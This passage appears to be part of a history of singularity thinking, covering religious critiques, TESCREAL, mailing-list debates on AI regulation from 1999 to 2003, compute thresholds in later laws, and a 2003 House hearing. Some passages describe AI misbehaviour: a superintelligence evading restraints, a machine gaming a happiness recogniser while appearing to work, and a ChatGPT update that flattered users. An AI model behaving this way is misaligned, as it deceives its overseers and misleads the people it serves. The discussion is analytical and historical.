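Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift the faithful bodily into heaven and leave everyone else behind to face disaster. Some preachers connected it with the bug. Jerry Falwell, a Baptist with a large television audience, sold a video about the bug and suggested that God might use it to humble the nation. *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999), an article for the business magazine Red Herring, mentions a 1980s poll in which 39 per cent of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that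 the Rapture would follow. The article reviews a travel book about groups awaiting the end of the world, including the Extropians, who jokingly called their own future "the technorapture".

People usually credit the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" to Ken MacLeod, a left-wing Scottish novelist. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) actually says "the Rapture for nerds". Shalizi (1999) quoted the words correctly in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, but "for" soon became "of". In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a discussion on the WELL about the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Stross said MacLeod had told him the phrase came from someone else.

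Extropians were making the joke by 1996, before MacLeod's novel, though he may have been the first to put the phrase into a book. In *Singularity-worship*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list on 2 December 1996, Forste (1996) complained about the list's endless discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". By September 1997 another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, was calling the enthusiasts "Rapturists".

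In the novel, MacLeod's heroine uses the phrase to sneer at people who turned themselves into superhuman machines. They succeeded in her world, and she is at war with their descendants on Jupiter. She despises the believers but doesn't think they were wrong about what was possible. In most arguments, the phrase also implies that the believers are wrong. According to the blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023), the nickname spoiled a useful term with a clear meaning.

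### The religious reading

Three writers turned the joke into a serious argument. In *Escape Velocity* (1996) Mark Dery, who had interviewed Moravec, called the wish to leave the body behind "a theology of the ejector seat". He thought it distracted people from poverty, pollution and other problems they would still have to solve on Earth. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the link with Christianity was historical, not just metaphorical. He traced it from medieval monks, who hoped the useful arts would help restore the perfection Adam had lost, to the builders of rockets and thinking machines. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared books by Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found in both a corrupt present, an imminent transformation, and a new world in which the saved have better bodies.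 He also argued that such promises helped roboticists win prestige and money.

Kevin Kelly remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Failed prophecies also often have dates that keep being postponed.

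The charge of wanting to escape the body fits Moravec and Kurzweil, who both hoped to copy minds into computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* treats this hope as the latest form of a very old wish to avoid death. The charge that only an elite will be saved also has a political version. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Paulina Borsook, who wrote for Wired, accused Max More of selfishness and elitism in a 1996 online debate.

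The best evidence for the religious reading comes from the Extropians' own mailing list. In December 1996 Anders Sandberg wrote that too many members saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", and that it had no more support than Marx's dictatorship of the proletariat. He warned that the idea could lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky, then 17, answered that he had not taken his views from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He said he had reasoned from what he knew of intelligence, and that he was working hard. But in the same message he wrote that nobody needed to think about what would happen afterwards, only about how to get there. He answered "of course" to the question of whether the superhuman "Powers" would be ethical, but he had no argument for that, and it was the most important thing to get right.

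Peter McCluskey, another member, found the idea of a sudden singularity highly motivating, because a single person might decide whether friendly or hostile beings ruled the future. Sandberg guessed that the idea would make 95 per cent of people passive. Yudkowsky (1997) conceded the point the following August in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. A professor who was breeding more efficient chickens had read Yudkowsky's essay and said he might retire, since all his work would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by pointing out that better chickens would feed people in the meantime. Sandberg suggested telling people that their choices would decide what kind of singularity they got. He wanted to avoid one in which a "nano-elite" left everyone else "in the dust".

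### What resemblance can prove

A member of the list wrote in February 2000 that the singularity had many qualities of a classic apocalypse and that all believers say theirs is the true one, adding, "But we probably really are right." The resemblance does not settle whether he was right. Vinge and Good had argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid series of improvements. The soundness of that argument does not depend on who likes its conclusion, so a critic has to find a faulty step, as Robin Hanson tried to do in 1998.

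The resemblance to religion does give a reason to discount what believers say. If people who long to escape death would announce a coming singularity whether or not one was coming, their announcement should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the odds. Anyone who wants to estimate those odds has to look at the computers instead.

A second reply is that Vinge did not promise salvation. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he asks whether events can be guided "so that we may survive". This is a good answer to critics who group Vinge with Kurzweil, and notably, Geraci built his case mainly on Moravec and Kurzweil. The reply is less decisive than it looks, because religious apocalypses are also full of destruction. But a believer in the Rapture expects to be saved, and Vinge gave nobody that assurance. Sullivan, who was 22 when he teased the Rapturists, explained that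 he feared the singularity because he might be "wiped out", not because computers made him uncomfortable.

The third reply is that forecasts have dates, so they can be checked when those dates arrive, but prophets have given dates too. *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* appeared in First Things on 20 May 2011, the day before the radio preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture. When nothing visible happened, Camping said that a spiritual judgment had taken place and that the world would end in October.

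### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

A forecast therefore needs more than a date. It should rest on steps that outsiders can test before the final event, and the forecaster should be able to name results that would count against it and should revise the estimate if they appear. Forecasts about the Year 2000 bug met these conditions well, Vinge's paper met them in part, and Camping's prediction did not meet them.

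| | The Year 2000 bug | Vinge's singularity | Camping's Rapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Mostly 1 January 2000 | Between 2005 and 2030 | 21 May 2011 |
| What outsiders could test first | Computers with their clocks set forward | Growth in computing power and in what programs can do | Nothing |
| What would have counted against it | Computers that passed the test | Hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s | Nothing before the day itself |
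| What happened | Experts cut their estimate for embedded chips | Hardware kept improving | Camping changed the date |

Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity fails the test because no observation made beforehand could count against it. His claim about machine intelligence passes because evidence could count against it. If AI had stopped improving in 2015, for example, believers who kept saying the singularity was twenty years away would have deserved the nickname.

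The same standard applies to sceptics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once gave a later date than Vinge's and has since revised it, as a forecaster should. In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Charles Stross wrote that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion", and that he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI "coming along any time now". He expected tools that improve themselves and defy human understanding, but are no more like people than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. His forecast about tools has held up well so far. He did badly on self-direction, since AI agents now plan and carry out software work that would take a skilled person many hours, though how human-like they are is still open to argument.

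### Gebru, Torres and Becker

The most influential recent version of the critique is a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movements they now criticise. Gebru and Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a belief in humanity's destiny in space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). Torres had already discussed the idea with R.U. Sirius, the former editor of Mondo 2000, for Mindplex. Torres considers the movements dangerous mainly because so many very rich people in technology have embraced them.

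Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements descend from 20th-century eugenics and still rank people by intelligence. Some evidence supports this. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom asserted in a 1990s message to the Extropians' list that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised for it in 2023. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test a machine meant to do everything, because testers need to know what a system is for and under what conditions it will operate. They therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes.

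In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the historical claim by pointing out that transhumanism has a long left-wing tradition, which the acronym hides. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that the seven movements disagree about too much to count as one ideology. On AI, some transhumanists want superintelligence as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky, who helped found the rationalist movement, has called for an international ban on large training runs. Ancestry in the eugenics movement is a good reason to examine what these people say about intelligence and human worth, but it cannot show whether a superhuman machine would be safe.

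The engineering claim is much stronger, and it does not depend on the history. People who fear superintelligence often make a similar claim, that developers are building general systems they do not know how to test. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should not build such systems. Yudkowsky, though an unlikely ally for them, concludes something close to this.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025) about what he sees as Silicon Valley's ideology of technological salvation. He argues that this ideology reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises its followers an escape from death and other limits, and gives billionaires a moral excuse for what they already wanted to do. He is most convincing on physics. Mars has toxic soil, hardly any air and dangerous radiation, so it would make a terrible refuge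 even after a catastrophe on Earth. He also stresses that exponential growth always ends. If the world's energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, in about 300 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

This is a sound objection to dreams of endless growth, but it has little bearing on when machines will surpass people. In 1997 Sullivan had asked Yudkowsky whether he did "really not believe in sigmoid curves", which describe rapid growth that later levels off. Such a curve has to flatten somewhere, but that need not be below human ability. Becker also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. He may be right, but a machine could still be better than people at research, persuasion and strategy.

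Becker and Torres worry that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm that AI companies are doing now. Yudkowsky's early writing shows that the believers' motives could be humane. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes his announcement that he had "had it" with dictatorships, torture chambers, disease and old age. But good motives do not settle what governments should do first. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru and three colleagues criticised the letter for spreading fear and hype about imaginary machine minds, but agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking AI-generated images and text. They also called for regulation that would force companies to disclose what data they had used.

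## The mailing-list arguments over regulating AI, 1999 to 2003

By 2023, many people who feared superhuman machines were calling for regulation of AI, as were Timnit Gebru and her colleagues. Twenty years earlier, hardly anyone with that fear was doing so. The subject came up now and then on the Extropians' mailing list and on SL4, a newer list about the singularity with close ties to the Singularity Institute. In three exchanges from the archives, members explained why they wanted governments to stay out of AI, and a few others disagreed.

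### The principle of Nonsuppression

Around the start of September 1999, Edwin Evans told the Extropians' list that he would not object if governments banned Eric Drexler's molecular assemblers, or even the sale of atomic force microscopes, which can move single atoms. He thought a ban might at least postpone a disaster, because nanotechnology took a lot of money and organisation to develop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19, replied on 1 September with *Principle of Nonsuppression* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He predicted two bad results. First, people who feared different technologies would sabotage one another's work until something killed them all. Second, either a country such as Iraq would get nanotechnology before the United States, or an AI project would have to work in secret, where no outsider could correct its mistakes. He suggested adding "Nonsuppression", or at least "non-initiation of suppression",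 to a code he had written for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. The milder version echoes the libertarian rule against initiating force, and his email signature included "Voting for Libertarians".

Yudkowsky also attacked a website whose "Transtopian" principles called conscious AI a great liability and said research on it should be "curbed if necessary". He thought politicians would never stop at one technology, so anyone who pushed for a law against nanotechnology would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill".

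The website's author, who signed himself den Otter, replied the same day and called this defeatist. Suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, he wrote, and without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". But he did not want an AI agency either. He doubted that the American military would obey a civilian ban, and he thought there were better ways to curb AI. The following March, he wrote that private individuals could contact the scientists most likely to succeed, and the people who funded them, and explain that their work might wipe out humanity. He hinted at "coercive" means in case persuasion failed, but did not describe them.

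The one respectable precedent for private persuasion came in 1974, when leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments and the colleagues did. But the American government soon made the resulting safety rules a condition of its research grants, so even this example came to rely on government enforcement.

Yudkowsky conceded part of the argument about nuclear weapons. He now opposed only the suppression of research and development, and was "fully in favor" of stopping the spread of a dangerous technology once somebody had it. He argued that if Zyvex, a Texas nanotechnology company, developed nanotechnology first, it should conquer the world at once to keep everyone else from catching up. An employee of a chip company complained about "control freaks". Yudkowsky answered that violence has a "stable Libertarian solution", in which people keep the means to fight and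 gang up on whoever attacks first, but that this fails with nanotechnology because the first attacker might kill all the others.

This concession gave up most of the principle, because stopping a technology from spreading requires knowing who is working on it, inspecting them and controlling their supplies, just as a regulator of research would. Den Otter added that nanotechnology and AI would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so the best way to prevent their spread was to delay them as long as possible.

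Robert Bradbury, another member, made the best objection to the nuclear comparison. Uranium mines and enrichment plants are large, expensive and easy to see, he wrote, whereas biotechnology and nanotechnology need less space and money every year. He had heard of scientists in Moscow who built an atomic force microscope during Russia's financial collapse. Whether governments could control AI therefore depended on whether building it would require large, visible facilities or could be done with little space and money, and nobody in the thread had much evidence about that.

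### Would there be Turing Police?

The argument resumed a year later, after Eugene Leitl, a subscriber in Munich, refused to rule out killing people who were about to release a technology that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky was appalled. "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope," he wrote on 29 September 2000, adding that any system of coercion would make things worse. He thought all he could do was write down what he knew about making AI friendly and try to be the first to build it.

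Brian Atkins, who had funded the Singularity Institute, was equally sure that nobody would intervene. He wrote that within 20 years at most, hackers and scientists everywhere would be dreaming up AIs, and that there would probably be no "Turing Police" to track them down. Members of the list took the term from a fictional agency in *Neuromancer* because they had no real one to cite.

Hal Finney disagreed, writing that superhuman AI could easily take longer than 20 years because chips might stop improving, software was improving slowly and AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He expected progress to come in small steps because people of ordinary intelligence had to do the work, and he expected companies to sell each improvement as it arrived. The public would therefore know and argue about AI long before a superhuman machine existed. If fear outweighed hope, he wrote, "we might well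 see Turing Police enforcing restrictions".

Atkins laughed at the idea of a well-informed public. He also doubted that any government would outlaw a kind of software that had become a huge market. He asked how a government would separate permitted programs from dangerous ones, and whether officials would "watch every line of code" that every hacker typed, in an age of strong encryption.

Finney had helped write PGP, so he knew better than most people what encryption could hide. He replied that he was "predicting, not recommending", and then questioned whether secret hackers could build a superhuman AI at all. He argued that it would be far harder than any open-source project so far, and that the reward would be so distant and uncertain that only people ideologically committed to AI would stay with it. He expected a few small, uncoordinated efforts with little chance of success.

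Finney was mostly right. Twenty years passed without superhuman AI, the technology reached the public in stages, and the most capable systems came from companies with enormous budgets. Atkins was right about the market, since no major government has outlawed general-purpose AI. But officials can watch the computers instead of the code, which is a simple answer to the question he meant as unanswerable. Leitl came close to this answer in the same thread when he pointed out that below a certain level of hardware, even perfect software could not exceed human ability. He still wanted no regulation until AI approached a "threat threshold", because the field was "already ailing".

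### The Singularity Institute's case against regulation

In June 2001, Yudkowsky set out his objections at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes, and compared three policies.

He rejected regulation mainly because he expected lawmakers to choose the wrong rules. Almost everyone who proposed a rule to him wanted unbreakable commands, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought such commands would fail because a machine more intelligent than its makers would get round any restraint it did not agree with. Even if lawmakers chose a better theory, a court could not check whether programmers had followed it. A law can order programmers to write well-organised code, but those who do not understand the idea will only produce code that looks well organised.

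He argued that a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. Otherwise the board would impose its mistakes on people who knew better. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. This was a weak point in his case, since people can be brilliant at making a machine more capable but careless about what it does. A board can also notice that researchers have skipped a test without knowing more than they do.

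He thought Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies was impossible. Most countries might agree to it, but computers would keep improving until a country outside the agreement could build an AI, then a small faction, then "a lone hacker in a basement". He argued that faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, so delay would make a disaster more likely. He recommended "selective support", in which people pick the technology they like and try to speed it up. This could work a little even with few supporters, whereas a ban needs political power before it does anything.

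The argument about delay holds only if computers keep getting faster during the delay. If it is sound, governments have a good reason to limit access to the fastest machines. Yudkowsky even wrote that with vast computing power, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects "but not a hundred". He did not consider limiting the number of projects, and he dismissed the idea of halting progress in chips by inviting its supporters to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test.

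### Hibbard takes up the challenge

Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who wanted an open design for AI, attacked this position on SL4 and another list. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued on 9 May that the owners of the most powerful AIs, not researchers, would set the AIs' goals. Those AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, not $5,000. Companies would want profit and governments military power. He thought only a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, could force them to protect everyone else, and the movement would need an agency to monitor AI development.

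Yudkowsky thought this missed the danger. He replied that few people want to destroy the world, but someone might do it by accident. A company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would not get rich, because it would not understand its machine well enough to survive. He thought it was hopeless to force Friendly AI on unwilling developers, since he doubted he could teach the method even to people who wanted to learn it. Hibbard answered that officials already checked the safety of nuclear power stations, which are also complex.

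On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation". Hibbard should name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that he believed would improve the chances of a safe singularity. Hibbard replied three days later, admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. His plan had six main parts:

1. Any machine that learns and can perform at least 10^15 operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.
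2. Weather models and most other large programs do not learn, so the rule would not touch them. Harmless learning programs above the threshold could get exemptions after an inspection.
3. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold, with competing designs and a budget large enough to attract the best people. In the milder version, outside projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and proved to them that they complied.
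4. Every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict sales of such chips to certified data centres.
5. The police would look for illegal projects through their use of computers and by recruiting informers, since an ambitious project needs many experts and experts quarrel.
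6. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold and create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hibbard took the fourth part from an industry plan to build copyright protection into computers, which he opposed. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. He also listed ways his own plan might fail. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles, or Ben Goertzel's company Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. On paper, each console could do about 6 billion operations a second, so a million of them would have reached about six times the threshold.

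He did not want any of this to begin in 2003. In an earlier message he had written that regulation would be counter-productive while AI research consisted of experiments with "nothing approaching real intelligence".

### Judging the plan

Yudkowsky objected to the rule about happiness. He wrote that a machine with that goal could satisfy it with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with them. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind considers the long term and would learn that people need families, freedom and meaningful work. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

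Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Hibbard cared about his wife and could tell from her voice how she was. But his rule would train the machine to get a favourable output from the recogniser, and a more intelligent machine would find more ways to do that, including ways that did people no good. Much weaker systems already have this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, and said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame.

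But the objection did not apply to the other five parts. Licences, inspectors, chip controls and treaties do not depend on any theory of what goals a machine should have. Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that somebody could enforce, and these were good answers. He replied, "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows," and he thought that made it dangerous.

Hibbard's threshold of 10^15 operations a second was a reasonable guess at the computing power of a human brain, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar figure in a long review in 2020. But Hibbard expected chips to stop improving at around 10^12. An ordinary smartphone now exceeds that, and a single Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Under his original threshold, anyone with one such chip would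 now be subject to inspection.

Twenty years later, lawmakers also used computing power to decide which AI systems deserve attention, although there is no sign they got the idea from Hibbard.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's plan, 2003 | Speed of a learning machine | 10^15 operations a second | A required goal, inspection, and a licence or a government monopoly |
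| President Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | Total operations in training; speed of a cluster | 10^26 in total; 10^20 a second | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Total operations in training | 10^25 | Testing and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Total operations in training | 10^26 | Reports of serious incidents; large companies also publish safety plans |

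Most recent thresholds measure the total computation used in training rather than the speed of the machine. A computer running at Hibbard's limit would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the European figure. Measuring the total makes sense for today's AI because its abilities depend heavily on how much training it has had, but officials can check a data centre's speed before anyone uses it. Biden's order used both measures, and its speed limit for clusters was 100,000 times Hibbard's.

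The laws' requirements are also much milder. None of the laws prescribes a machine's goals, reserves AI development for the government or makes developers get a licence. A bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 is closer to Hibbard's chip controls. It would make exported AI chips report their location.

His worry about Novamente applies to all of these rules. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of 64 in four years, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering systems it was meant to cover. The European Commission can adjust its threshold for this reason.

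### Why government was absent

A history of these arguments has to explain both why people on the lists seldom asked governments for help and why governments did not act on superhuman AI without being asked.

Libertarian conviction explains some of the members' silence. More than half of the Extropians who answered their 2002 poll called themselves libertarians or anarchists. James Rogers, who thought regulation would be useless, added in the Turing Police thread that "I disagree with it on principle". In *superlative summary* (2007), a blog post critical of transhumanism, a sympathetic correspondent agreed that libertarian ideologues were common in the movement and frustrating. Principle would have been reason enough for people like Rogers, but not for Yudkowsky, who had been willing to let a nanotechnology company conquer the world, or for den Otter, who praised big governments for their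 stability and still left them out of his plans.

More people argued that enforcement was impossible. Vinge had argued that a ban only changes who gets the technology first, and the government's defeat over encryption seemed to prove that nobody could police software. In March 2000, Dan Fabulich asked den Otter whether he was going to outlaw debuggers, since Yudkowsky's plan began with a better one. This belief ruled out a ban but not all regulation. Hibbard also considered prohibition technically impossible, and he concluded that governments should license AI instead.

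Yudkowsky's main reason for staying away from Congress was fear of bad regulation, which would have been enough even if he had thought enforcement was easy. On the SL4 mailing list, the fear extended to voters. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, so it made no sense to trust them with the singularity. Hibbard said this contempt for ordinary people reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s.

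Some hoped that a small group would build safe AI first, which would make government unnecessary. If one good project could reach superintelligence within days and then protect everybody, a regulator could only slow it down. This argument satisfied the Singularity Institute, whose whole plan depended on it, but few other people expected to build the machine themselves. In May 2006 Hibbard sent a question to a singularity conference at Stanford. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked whether the institute meant its AI to take over the world before governments had time to react. He had also complained, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulation. James Hughes, the sociologist who had studied the Extropians' politics, agreed that the subject had received too little attention.

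The weakness of AI explains the silence in Washington better than any of these four beliefs, since few members of Congress had ever heard of the Extropians. In 2003 no program could hold a sensible conversation, and nobody could demonstrate the danger of AI the way anyone could demonstrate the Year 2000 bug. Governments acted quickly once AI became impressive, even though there were still libertarians in Silicon Valley. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year Biden had signed his order and 28 countries had discussed catastrophic risks from AI at a summit in England.

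Congress had also lost a source of advice in 1995, when the new Republican majority, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, closed its Office of Technology Assessment to save about $22 million a year. The office, founded in 1972, wrote long studies of new technologies, including AI research in 1985 and encryption in 1994. It worked under a board of six senators and six representatives from both parties, and it set out options and left the choice to Congress. Closing it probably made Congress slower to understand computers, but this cannot be the main reason Congress did not act on superhuman AI. Britain, Germany and the European Parliament kept similar offices and did not regulate superhuman AI either. Congress also dealt with the Year 2000 bug without the office.

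The weakness of AI alone would have kept governments out, but it does not explain why people who expected superhuman machines prepared so little for governments to take an interest later. Hibbard and Leitl both thought it was too early for regulation, but only Hibbard drafted any. Most of the others were inclined against regulation by their politics, their view of encryption and their low opinion of Congress, and removing one of these reasons would probably have changed few minds.

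LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopaedia entry, notes that several writers had called for regulation but were vague about the details. It also mentions John McGinnis, a law professor, who argued in 2010 that the government should fund safety research and not regulate AI at all, partly because he feared an arms race between countries. Academic work on the subject was still new in 2016, when Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* which features of superintelligence should shape government policy.

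### Yudkowsky calls for a halt

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time that a six-month pause in training powerful AI was not enough, and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He said governments should shut down the big clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. In 2000 he had asked Leitl for "no more talk of nuclear threats". He has insisted that his position is different because he now wants states to act under an open agreement and opposes violence by individuals.

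He repeated the demand in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips perform roughly 10^16 operations a second, only about ten times the threshold Hibbard had proposed in answer to Yudkowsky's challenge. In November 2025 the institute's governance researchers published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Yudkowsky was still calling for an international halt in 2026.

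He had changed his mind about safety more than about politicians. In 2001 he expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programmers' time, and he trusted the best researchers to do it. By 2022 he was writing that his own institute had failed to find a method and that nobody else was close. Once he believed that any project would kill everyone, whoever ran it, he no longer had reason to worry that regulation would obstruct a good one.

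His old objection to legislation also has less force against a halt. He had doubted that any court could verify that a company had built a Friendly AI, and he may still be right, but a court can verify that a building contains ten thousand chips.

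## The 2003 congressional hearing on nanotechnology and superhuman AI

The Science Committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on nanotechnology on 9 April 2003, seven weeks before Bill Hibbard sent the SL4 list his plan for licensing AI. Two of the four witnesses, Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, had expected superhuman machines for years. The others were Langdon Winner, the political theorist who had criticised cyberlibertarianism in 1997, and Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University in Texas. One congressman asked all four when an intelligence greater than any human's would arrive. By December, the United States had a law that mentioned superhuman AI.

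### Why the committee met

The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill with Mike Honda, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, to make the government's nanotechnology programme permanent. According to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the White House's funding requests for the programme had grown from $464 million in 2001 to $849 million for 2004. Hardly any of this money paid for research on what nanotechnology might do to people. The National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the technology's social effects in 2001, received few and funded none.

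The committee's staff prepared a background paper, which appears with the transcript in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). They summarised Bill Joy's Wired article on self-copying machines and added that many experts thought it belonged in science fiction. They also mentioned *Prey*, Michael Crichton's recent novel about murderous swarms of tiny robots. Boehlert said he did not fear that such machines would turn the world into "gray goo", but he worried that the debate might turn into gray goo.

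### What the witnesses wanted from government

Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, argued against Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. He said nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so a country could not abandon it without abandoning nearly all technology, and only a totalitarian government could enforce that. He thought existing safety rules were enough for the tiny particles already on sale. For self-copying machines, he used the example of computer viruses, which he argued the software industry had kept down to a nuisance by constantly improving its defences, even though it had no regulator and did not license its programmers.

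Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas new materials may enter people's bodies and the environment. The objection is strong because a company can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a backup, but nobody can do that to a person or a river. Kurzweil had also weakened the comparison in his written testimony by explaining how a determined attacker could get past each safeguard he recommended. He concluded that defenders would have to stay a step ahead, but that strategy works only if they can survive the attacks they fail to stop.

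Kurzweil supported some new restrictions, under what he called "fine-grained relinquishment". This meant giving up narrow and especially dangerous tasks, such as modifying cold and flu viruses to make them deadlier. He told the members that regulation would have to deal with these tasks. Otherwise he wanted open debate, more money for defensive technology, and 3 to 5 per cent of the research budget for ethical, legal and social questions.

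Winner wanted ordinary citizens to take part in the decisions. He proposed small citizen panels, selected much like juries, that would read documents, question experts and advise Congress, beginning with whether military nanotechnology would make Americans safer. He warned against leaving the job to professional ethicists, who in his experience rarely say "no" to the scientists they work with. He also thought that, other things being equal, people should prefer technologies whose effects they can reverse, and should test new ones on a small, contained scale first.

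In his written statement, Winner criticised promoters who call a technology "inevitable", because the word implies that no one else has a legitimate part in the decision. Of the other witnesses, Kurzweil had already called nanoscale technologies inevitable, and Peterson, who spoke after Winner, said their development "looks inexorable" to her.

Peterson argued that delay could make nanotechnology more dangerous. In 2003 a project to build molecular machines would have to be large and therefore easy to monitor, but as tools improved, smaller groups would be able to do the same work in places that were hard to monitor. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AI two years earlier, but he wanted governments to keep out, while Peterson asked them for a well-funded international research programme with arms-control inspections. She also expected the voluntary safety rules drafted by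 her Foresight Institute to gradually become legal requirements, as the early rules for biotechnology had. She shared much of Yudkowsky's view of the future, so her testimony is good evidence that this view did not by itself rule out a role for the state.

Colvin was more concerned about particles already in sunscreen than about robots. She said nobody knew whether the particles were safe, and that people who eat enough nanoscale silver turn blue. As a chemist, she thought many proposed designs for self-copying machines could not work. She wanted 5 per cent of the research budget to go to studies of nanotechnology's effects on society and the environment, and she wanted the government to study the materials before regulating them.

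### Quagmires and test bans

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who had been a libertarian activist in his youth, objected to even this much supervision. He asked whether the witnesses meant to put sociology majors in charge of the engineers, and said bureaucracy turned "pure energy into solid waste". He expected panels to give a platform to "the very nuts" who had turned Europeans against genetically modified food. Kurzweil replied that debate differed from regulation, and that he shared Rohrabacher's worry about regulation. Winner said he had proposed panels of ordinary people because experts who claim to know the public interest may be wrong.

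Rohrabacher had a point about citizens' panels, which can delay good work and give loud groups more influence than they deserve. But the proposal was for panels that would give advice, and he responded as though they would be able to veto projects, which nobody at the hearing had suggested.

David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, gave the best reply to the claim that governments cannot restrain science. He said the treaty against nuclear tests is "nothing but a ban on experimentation", and that many nations had agreed to it. He put the Church's treatment of Galileo at the other extreme, as a ban that did only harm, and said Congress's job was to draw lines between such cases. The treaty disproves the general claim that a government cannot limit an experiment that offers a military advantage, though a ban on AI experiments might not work, because most research is harder to detect than nuclear tests.

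### Sherman's question

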